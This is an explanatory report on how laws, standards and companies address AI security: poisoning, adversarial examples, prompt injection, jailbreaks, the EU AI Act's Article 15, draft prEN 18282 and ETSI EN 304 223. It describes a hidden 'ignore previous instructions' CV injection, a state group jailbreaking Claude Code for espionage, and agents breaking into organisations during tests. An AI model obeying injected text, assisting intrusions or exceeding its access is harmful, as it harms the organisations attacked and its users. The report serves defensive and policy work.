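# How governments, standards bodies and AI companies are responding to AI security risks

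## AI security threats and the kinds of rule that address them

AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers and protecting people from harmful uses of AI. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written many rules for it. Some of these rules are backed by fines, and others only by the reputations of those who signed them.

Most of these rules concern machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions a developer writes line by line. Training uses a large body of examples to adjust many numbers, called the model weights, until the outputs are good enough. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest current capability, though each law sets its own threshold for the term.

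The rules address three problems: attacks on an AI system, doubt about where its data came from, and harmful use of a system that works as intended. A rule can address one of these thoroughly without addressing the other two.

### Attacks on an AI system

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps working as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The oldest line of research on it concerns evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input, called an adversarial example, that makes a trained model give a wrong output. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put printed patches, based on attacks from earlier papers, on STOP signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs and checked whether four car models on sale in the United States still recognised the signs. The patches worked every time against one function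 of certain cars, but they had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Much of the difference probably comes from the software around the model. Once these cars detect a sign, they remember it until they have passed it, so a patch that hides a sign has to fool the model every time. If a patch succeeds 90% of the time and the car gets 20 independent looks on its approach, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. A fake sign only has to fool the model once, so even if it works on only 10% of looks, it has an 88% chance of succeeding over the same 20 looks.

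The models themselves are still vulnerable. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that object detectors failed to detect people wearing printed patches across a range of angles and distances. A detector is only one part of a car, so the result does not show how a commercial vehicle would respond.

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants or alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025) simulated this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* by adding false medical information to a popular training data set for language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Even a small amount of false information produced models whose answers could endanger patients.

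In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's task. The attacker needs no access to the training data. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses the example of a recruiter who has a language model score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate does this without access to the recruiter's system, and the recruiter may not see the text.

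In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is usually the user. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. These include the model's training to refuse harmful requests and, often, a safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones, because a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful requests rather than a single behaviour.

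An employee or intruder who steals a model's weights can run the model on other hardware, where the developer's safety classifiers and account bans no longer apply. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training a new model on its outputs. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its Claude models. NIST, the US standards agency, maintains a much fuller taxonomy of attacks.

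### Where the data came from

Data provenance is a record of where data came from, who changed it and what rights govern its use. Without this record, a developer may train on data that nobody has checked since it was collected.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an attacker can exploit this. Many large image data sets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. Some of the web domains expire in the meantime, and anyone can buy an expired domain and serve whatever they like from the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, a share that is often enough for known poisoning attacks. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each of the ten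 data sets they examined.

Researchers also described a second way to poison training data, through Wikipedia. Its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the site's downloadable snapshots capture pages in a predictable order, so an attacker can time a false edit to land just before a page is captured. Editors then correct the live page, but the false version stays in the training data.

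A long-established remedy for the expired domains is for the publisher of a data set to attach a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, to every item. Anyone who downloads an item can then check that it hasn't changed. Six of the ten data sets adopted such checks after the researchers warned their maintainers. The checks also reject harmless changes, such as a resized image. A matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged, not that its content was true or that anyone had the right to use it.

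### Harmful use of a working system

Misuse is the use of a working AI system to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks, weapons work or fake sexual images. It can involve the same functions that other people use legitimately, such as when a fraudster has a model draft a warm message.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps for defrauding users and surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. The company chose the most notable cases, so they show the variety of misuse but not how common it is.

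Misuse of AI systems and attacks on them often occur together, usually because a jailbreak, which is a failure of robustness, permits the misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case from September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state jailbroke Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The group got past the model's refusal to help attackers by deceiving it about the purpose of the work, then used it against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The model still coded well enough to do 80–90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, though it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

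Ordinary theft can also lead to other attacks. In one of the 2026 cases, criminals stole a victim's API key, the credential that lets a company's software call an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stealing the key required no jailbreak, so a rule on jailbreaks would not have prevented it. Similarly, an expired domain is a gap in provenance that becomes a poisoning attack when someone buys the domain and uses it to serve false images.

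### Why ordinary software security is not enough

Engineers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by finding the faulty lines, correcting them and sending out an update. The standard example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can now prevent this with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat whatever arrives through the form as data and never as a command. The fix took about a decade of breaches to spread, but the flaw is now rare on websites.

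David C argues that prompt injection will probably never have such a cure. A language model takes in one stream of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to its user's instructions or by marking outside text as outside text. Blocking known phrases achieves less, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. The remaining option is to limit the damage with conventional code. While an assistant is reading emails from strangers, it should not have access to any tool that its owner would not hand to a stranger. If a business cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

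Evasion and jailbreaks are both difficult to fix because they exploit behaviour that the model learned, which is spread across its weights, so there is no line of code to correct. Developers can retrain the model or put a classifier in front of it, then test again by red-teaming, which means attacking the system as an adversary would. Red-teaming can reveal a flaw, but finding none may only mean that the testers ran out of time.

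The best public evidence on progress in safeguards comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has evaluated more than 30 advanced models. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. It also reports that, of two models released six months apart, the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. That comparison concerns biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily, and the institute found that protection varies widely with the developer, the type of request and whether the weights are public. Safeguards can therefore improve greatly while remaining incomplete, so it makes sense to measure them by how much effort an attack takes.

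A law can require a company to fix a known bug within thirty days, but no company could comply with a law requiring a chatbot that nobody can jailbreak. Lawmakers can instead require testing, records, limits on what a system may do, and a prompt response when something goes wrong.

Conventional security still provides much of the protection. Access controls and checks on staff protect model weights as they would any valuable file. Hashes protect a data set from later tampering. In the cars that resisted the stickers, much of the resistance came from an ordinary memory function rather than a better model.

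### Who can enforce what

A statute, passed by a legislature, has the most force because regulators or prosecutors can investigate and seek penalties with the backing of the courts. National authorities and the European Commission share enforcement of the European Union's AI Act. In American states, the attorney general commonly enforces the law.

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. No regulator can fine a company merely for ignoring the standard, but a company that does so has to show by other means that it complies with the law, and few will want to do the extra work.

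In the United States, the president can issue executive orders, which bind federal agencies but reach private companies only where an existing statute gives the government power over them. Under export controls, for example, the Commerce Department can forbid a company to supply a technology to foreigners and penalize it for a breach. The government can act very fast this way, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend access to models in a case involving a jailbreak of one of them, Fable 5. Other orders do not require companies to do anything. Executive Order 14409, also of June 2026, invites developers to give the government 30 days with certain new models before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers may decline.

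Nobody enforces voluntary guidance directly. It acquires force if a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature later copies it into law.

The last kind of rule is company policy. A company can enforce its policy against users by blocking requests and closing accounts, but outsiders can do little to enforce it against the company unless a statute makes the promise binding. Four leading developers agreed at Britain's Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

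The first wave of policy used the weaker instruments. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which invoked the Defense Production Act, a statute on industry and national defence, to make developers of the largest models report their red-team results and how they protected model weights to the government. The initial threshold for reporting was a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Four weeks later, agencies from 18 countries endorsed the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, which cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The American partner in the project, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, described the contents as recommendations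 and called them "essential", but imposed no duty to follow them (CISA, 2023). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, which they would set themselves. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to red-teaming, to protecting unreleased weights and, in the extreme, to not developing or deploying a model whose risks they cannot keep below the threshold. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, one of 78 listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It was the only one of the three measures with legal force over companies, and had lasted less than fifteen months.

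Judging any such measure requires knowing whom it binds, which of the three problems it addresses, and how compliance is checked. Biden's reporting rule, for example, bound developers of models above a computing threshold and owners of very large computing clusters, but not those who only used a model. It addressed theft of weights and misuse, and required companies to report how they protected the training process from tampering, but it did not mention the origin of training data. To show compliance, companies were to send the government reports on their own tests.

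## The EU AI Act's security duty for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes resistance to attack a legal duty only for high-risk AI systems (Article 15). Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that need an outside safety assessment under the product laws listed in Annex I.

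The duty falls on the provider, the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. An employer that buys a CV-screening system is a deployer, with separate duties. Providers do not have to comply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the start to December 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2028 for products.

### What Article 15 requires

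The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle, but it gives no figures. Under paragraph 2, the Commission must encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but the paragraph does not mention cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

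Paragraph 4 covers failures that occur without an attacker. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup systems and fail-safe plans.

The same paragraph covers systems that keep learning after sale, which can develop feedback loops. For example, a CV screener might retrain every month on the candidates it has shortlisted. If it starts with a slight preference for one university, its shortlists will contain more of that university's graduates, and the next retraining will strengthen the preference. The provider must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible.

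Attackers appear only in paragraph 5. A high-risk system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical measures must address the following, "where appropriate":

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, such as a language model downloaded from a public site;
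- adversarial examples, or model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information such as training data or the model's parameters;
- model flaws, which the article does not define.

Paragraph 5 of Article 15 limits the duty to attacks by third parties. An employer who deliberately uses a hiring system to reject pregnant applicants is misusing it, but does not count as an attacker. Article 15 covers data provenance only where bad data would let an attacker poison the system, though Article 10 has separate rules on training data.

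The words "where appropriate" let the provider decide, at least at first, which of the five items matter for its system and how much to do about each. A provider that trains a small model from scratch on its own records could reasonably conclude that model poisoning is not a concern, since it uses no pre-trained components. It is harder to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator may disagree with the provider on either point, and a court may have to settle the disagreement.

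The duty has to allow some flexibility, because nobody can yet build a language model that resists every prompt injection. But two competent engineers relying only on the text of Article 15 could examine the same system and disagree about whether it was lawful.

### How the draft standard would make the duty checkable

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing a technical standard, *prEN 18282*, to make paragraph 5 more specific. The scope of the May 2026 draft repeats much of the paragraph's wording and adds that the standard provides objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The standard is separate from ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard that was developed from Britain's security code.

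Under the draft, the provider first describes the system, the setting in which it operates and the assets that need protection. It then identifies weaknesses specific to AI, the threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks, and decides which risks to accept. Next, it selects its measures. The clause on selecting measures is the longest because it has 25 headings, covering prevention, detection, response, resolution and control for each of the five items in Article 15. The provider then tests the system and documents the whole process.

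The tests include red-teaming and cover resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. One heading concerns what the tester assumes the attacker knows. This assumption can decide the result, because a system may resist one attacker and fail against another with different knowledge. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which change to an input will alter the output most, while one without them has to submit inputs and observe the outputs.

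The draft states that AI security techniques are more mature for some kinds of system than for others. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Its section on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page of a document of more than fifty, so it is unlikely to set detailed thresholds for each attack and type of system. An inspector could easily check whether a provider had followed the steps, but would need judgement to decide whether the system was secure enough.

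The draft does not cover conventional cybersecurity. Other standards and rules apply if, for example, a thief uses a stolen password to copy an employer's store of CVs.

The draft does not yet have legal effect. DIN (2026), Germany's standards body, published it on 15 May, took public comments until 15 July and charges about €150 for a copy. The usual next step is a formal vote by the national standards bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track for AI standards that lets CEN and CENELEC skip this vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. This saves time, but they then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a serious gap that a reviewer finds may remain until the second edition.

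prEN 18282 is expected to be published on 12 January 2027. The European Commission then has to review the text and, according to its *General FAQ*, will cite it in the Official Journal only if it accurately reflects the law. The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it gained legal effect on 14 October. If the Commission also takes about three months over prEN 18282, it will cite the standard in mid-April 2027, seven to eight months before the first providers have to comply.

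Once the standard is cited, a provider that followed it would have a presumption of conformity, so authorities would need evidence to the contrary to find a breach. prEN 18282 supports only paragraph 5, so the provider would have to show accuracy and resistance to ordinary faults in some other way.

Some providers will also be able to comply through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. An AI system that meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, added this rule to the AI Act. How well the rule protects AI systems will depend on whether those declarations deal properly with attacks such as data poisoning,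 which most digital products never face.

What Article 15 requires in practice therefore depends largely on documents written outside the legislature. In November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

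### An example: screening CVs

A company might sell employers a system in which a language model reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Hiring is an Annex III use, so Article 15 will apply to the system from December 2027. The table gives one plausible attack for each item in paragraph 5, with evidence that would fit the draft standard's headings on testing and documentation.

| Item in Article 15 | Who might exploit it, and how | Evidence the provider could show |
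|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A recruitment agency submits hundreds of fake applications, hoping the provider will train on them | Records of where the training data came from; tests of how far planted CVs shift the scores |
| Model poisoning | Someone tampers with the open language model that the provider builds on, so that a secret phrase raises any score | The model's source and cryptographic hash; results of a search for hidden triggers |
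| Adversarial examples | An applicant hides an instruction to the model in white text on a white page | Scores for the same CVs with and without hidden text |
| Confidentiality attacks | A competitor submits thousands of CVs and trains a copy of the model on the scores | Limits on the number of submissions; results of the provider's own attempts to copy the model |
| Model flaws | An applicant discovers that the model overvalues a certain phrase and repeats it | A list of known weaknesses, with the fix or limit applied to each |

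The hidden instruction is probably the easiest of these attacks, since it requires only a word processor. It is a form of prompt injection. Article 15 does not use that term, but its reference to inputs designed to cause a mistake is broad enough to cover it. The draft standard is more specific. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, such as faint noise added to a picture, and separately defines indirect prompt injection, the kind this applicant uses. However, its clause on threats to generative AI is at most about a page long.

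To produce the evidence, the provider might take 1,000 CVs, add a hidden instruction to a copy of each, and score both versions. If 40 applicants moved from rejection to interview, the attack would have a success rate of 4%. Article 15 does not specify whether 4% is acceptable. The provider could try to lower the rate by passing only visible text to the model, and could limit the harm by having a person read every CV the system recommends. It would then repeat the test and record the results of both tests.

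The results go into the technical documentation, which must show that the system complies and give authorities enough information to check. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. Nobody outside the company has to approve the screener before it goes on sale, because biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which the law provides outside assessors. A national authority could examine the documentation later. If the same company or group also makes the general-purpose model the screener is built on, the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, would generally do this instead.

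Authorities will thus rely heavily on providers' own tests. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. Ticking that box shows that a test took place, but an authority would also need to see how hard the testers tried and what they found.

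### Where the legal terms and the research differ

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) compared Article 15 with the machine-learning literature and found several mismatches. The paper came out more than a year before the draft standard, so readers can check which of its concerns the draft addresses.

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the Act puts accidents under robustness, in paragraph 4, and attacks under cybersecurity, in paragraph 5. Adversarial robustness is therefore legally a matter of cybersecurity. The draft standard keeps this division, which can split a single problem in two. For example, paragraph 4 applies if unusual formatting confuses the CV screener by accident, but paragraph 5 applies if an applicant chose the formatting to confuse it, even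 though the engineer's fix may be the same.

Article 15 also applies to systems, while much of the research tests models. A system includes everything around the model, such as filters and databases, which can greatly change the result. In the car tests described earlier, much of the resistance probably came from the software around the model. The draft defines models and systems separately and has a heading for composite and red-team testing, so providers at least have a section under which to test how the parts behave together.

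The paper also questions the words "consistently" and "as resilient as possible". A screener that is 90% accurate every month performs consistently in one sense, yet may give very different scores to two almost identical CVs. The draft's closest provision is a heading on lifecycle triggers for testing, which should help catch a decline over time but would not settle which kind of consistency the law requires. "As resilient as possible" comes from paragraph 4, which this standard does not cover. Taken literally, the phrase would require every available improvement, however expensive or damaging to accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1.

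"Model flaws" is a puzzling item in a list of attacks, since a flaw is a weakness that an attack might exploit. The draft defines it as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. A note to the definition adds that flaws exist independently of external attacks. This is not quite consistent with the definition, under which a weakness that nobody has exploited would not yet be a flaw. The term is also very broad, because another note lists "insufficient constraints on model behaviour" as a source of flaws, which could describe the cause of almost any jailbreak.

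The drafters have gone further on organisational measures, such as staff training and rules on who may change the training data. Paragraph 4 requires such measures, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, an omission that Nolte, Rateike and Finck criticise. The draft standard covers both, though its annex of recommended organisational controls is only informative, so a provider could follow the standard without adopting those controls.

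### The case for and against the delay

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Its plan tied the start to the availability of standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, instead chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

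The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit parts of Article 15 for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. It moves machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

In the preamble to the Omnibus, legislators justify the delay by arguing that companies lacked the means to comply. Standards and national authorities were both late, which made compliance more expensive than expected and raised the risk that countries would interpret the rules differently. The slow progress of prEN 18282 supports this argument. Germany's public enquiry on the draft closed less than three weeks before the original deadline, and no standard under the Act had yet gained legal effect. Without the delay, providers would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant and risk a fine if they guessed wrong.

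The Act's original timetable also left little time to write standards, with only two years between its entry into force and the first high-risk duties. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the average European standard takes six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four.

However, the attacks are already possible. An applicant can hide text in a CV today, and Article 15 will not require the provider to do anything about it for about another year. The article can work without a standard, because a standard is only one way to show compliance. Providers have known the text since 2024, and the 1,000-CV test above would take an engineer a few days at most. The Commission could also have used common specifications, which can stand in for standards that are not ready.

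A stronger objection is that the delay exempts more systems. The high-risk duties apply to a system that reached the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act had a similar exemption, but a later start date means more systems qualify. If the provider sells a single copy of its screener in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but those for private employers have no such deadline. The exemption also gives a provider a reason not to redesign an old system, even when a redesign would make it more secure.

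The lack of standards is a good reason to delay a vague duty backed by fines, but not to exempt systems sold before the duty starts. Providers of those systems can also use the standards once they exist.

### The ban on nudification apps

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or to show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers nudification apps, which do this to ordinary photographs. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Unlike Article 15, both bans apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

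A provider breaks the law if it supplies a system intended for this purpose. It can also break the law by supplying a general image generator if the forbidden output is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. It treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

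This rule on misuse includes a duty of adversarial robustness. Providers must account for the ways users can be expected to get around the safeguards, and respond when someone observes or reports a successful attempt. A provider could therefore be in breach if its image generator refuses a direct request but complies when the user calls the picture a medical illustration. A single obscure jailbreak probably would not put the provider in breach if its safeguards were up to date and it dealt with the problem once it knew.

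Models with public weights are harder to deal with, since the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Under the preamble, the corrective measures expected of a provider depend on how it released the system. If someone has to retrain an open model extensively before it will produce the forbidden images, the original developer has a good defence, because such retraining is a significant technical modification. Anyone who then supplies the altered version as a nudification app falls under the ban as its provider.

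The ban carries the Act's heaviest penalties. Under Article 99, a large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €15 million or 3% for a breach of Article 15. Users are liable only if they are deployers who set out to make such material, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore covers the company that supplies an app but not a teenager who uses it at home to make a fake nude of a classmate, although criminal law may still apply to the teenager.

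## Britain's security code and the European standard based on it

Companies that want to secure an AI system before the EU's high-risk duties begin can already follow a finished European standard, EN 304 223. It is based on a code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. Both are voluntary, but the standard is fairly specific about who should do what, and it applies whether or not a system is high-risk.

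### How the code became a standard

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote the code with the NCSC. The government intended it as the basis for a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body that works on telecommunications and other digital technology. ETSI published its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* (2025) reported that the specification looked indistinguishable from the British code at first glance, with the same 13 principles and five phases. ETSI had credited its own committee, but a spokesperson then told the magazine that the two British bodies' work had been "foundational".

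A technical specification needs approval only from the responsible ETSI committee. A European Standard also goes to national standards bodies for comment and a vote, and if it passes, they have to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. According to ETSI's standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the approval process ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text. Turning the British code into a European Standard took about eleven months, partly because ETSI started from a finished text.

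National adoption does not make a standard compulsory. EN 304 223 is also not a harmonised standard, so a company that follows it is not presumed to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282 to provide that presumption.

### Phases, principles and the word "shall"

The standard covers AI models and systems, including generative AI, but is not meant for academics who build systems only for research and will never deploy them. It divides a system's life into five phases.

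| Phase | Principles | One thing the standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function and performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | Security training for staff includes AI threats |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | The organisation keeps an inventory of its models, data and other assets |
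| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | Users learn how the system will use and store their data |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | The operator logs what the system and its users do |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | The organisation securely deletes data and configuration details when it retires a system |

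The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Under ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet to claim that it follows the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. Forty-nine of the provisions contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

The balance between requirements and recommendations varies by principle. All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, but four of the six on testing and three of the four on monitoring are only recommendations. An organisation could therefore claim to follow the standard without using independent security testers or checking its logs for signs of an attack.

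### Who does what

Most of the duties fall on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy or maintain it in an organisation. Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

In the earlier example of a system that scores CVs, the company that builds the system by adapting an open language model is a developer, and an employer that installs it is a system operator. If the employer also supplies its past hiring records for training, it is a data custodian too and has to make sure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of those records. The recruiters who read the scores are end-users, whom the other groups are expected to inform and protect.

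The division matters most when the developer cannot solve a problem. The developer then has to tell the operators about the threat so that they can plan for it, and the operators have to tell the end-users. For example, no complete fix exists for hidden instructions, so the maker of the CV screener would have to tell the employer about them. The employer could then decide whether a person should check the scores.

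The applicants have a weaker position. The standard defines its last group, "affected entities", as people and technologies that AI systems or their decisions do *not* directly affect. The "not" is probably a drafting slip, since read literally it excludes a rejected applicant. The wording makes little practical difference, because only one provision mentions affected entities, and it merely recommends helping them during and after a security incident.

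### Threat modelling and prompt injection

The standard requires developers and system operators to analyse the threats to their system and manage the risks. This includes threat modelling, in which engineers work out how someone might attack a system and what to do about it. The standard only recommends ("should" rather than "shall") that the analysis cover data poisoning and two attacks on privacy. In model inversion, an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in that data.

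The organisation has to repeat the analysis whenever it introduces a new setting. For instance, if the employer switched on a feature that let the screener visit applicants' personal websites, any of those sites could contain hidden instructions. Developers also have to manage the risk from functions a system does not need, such as a model's ability to read images when the system uses only text.

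Indirect prompt injection, such as hidden text in a CV, appears by name only in the introduction. No provision is devoted to it, but several general ones apply. Developers and operators have to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which the standard defines broadly enough to include crafted text, and they have to check and clean inputs. Probably the most useful provision limits an AI system that interacts with other systems or data sources to the access it needs to function. This is close to David C's advice to limit the damage with conventional controls. A successful attacker can do much less with a screener that can write a score but cannot send emails or open personnel files.

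### Poisoned data and its records

The standard is more specific about data poisoning. It assumes that public training data may be poisoned and that developers will probably discover this only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a scraped page's web address, and the date and time of collection.

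The date is useful because a source can be sound one month and poisoned the next, as with the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues examined. If someone reports that an attacker bought a domain on 3 March, a developer with these records can check whether it downloaded anything from the domain after that date and which models it trained on the material. Without the download date, it would have to treat every file from that domain as suspect. The records do not stop the attack, and a developer that finds poisoned files may still face an expensive retraining.

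Other provisions could catch some poisoning earlier. Developers, operators and data custodians have to check and clean data, and repeat this when they revise a model in response to user feedback or when it keeps learning in use. Developers have to publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they share, so that recipients can verify them. Operators are advised, but not required, to be able to restore a system to a known good state.

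### Testing without a pass mark

Developers have to test every model and system before release as part of a security assessment, and operators have to test again before deployment, with the developer's help. Anyone who plans to use a model already on the market has to rerun its evaluations instead of relying on the published results. After a major update, developers should test the system as if it were new.

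The standard does not specify which attacks to try, how long to try them or how many may succeed. Whether hidden instructions moved 4% or 40% of rejected CVs to interview in the developer's test, the developer would have met the requirement to test. The requirement to "withstand" attacks might rule out a screener with the 40% rate, but the standard gives no figure for that either. It lets operators weigh the cost of controls against their own tolerance for risk and states that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk with controls in place.

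Leaving out fixed thresholds is reasonable for a baseline that covers everything from a spam filter to a frontier model, since no single threshold would suit them all. But two companies can follow the standard and sell products with very different levels of security, so a customer would need to see the test results as well as the claim of compliance. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, describes how to assess a system against the provisions.

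Customers are also the most likely to enforce EN 304 223. An organisation has to investigate an outside AI supplier before working with it, and should ensure that the supplier follows the standard. A large bank or hospital that adopted the standard could make compliance a term of its contracts.

The standard covers misuse only briefly. Developers and operators should tell users which uses are prohibited, but the standard does not require models to refuse requests for malware. It also does not require anyone to report an attack to a government, although organisations need a plan for handling incidents and a public policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities.

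### What Britain announced in October 2026

The British government took up incident reporting and several other measures on 12 October 2026. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had recently broken into outside organisations during tests. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a major attack on Britain like the recent breach of Australian health systems "likely, if not inevitable" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

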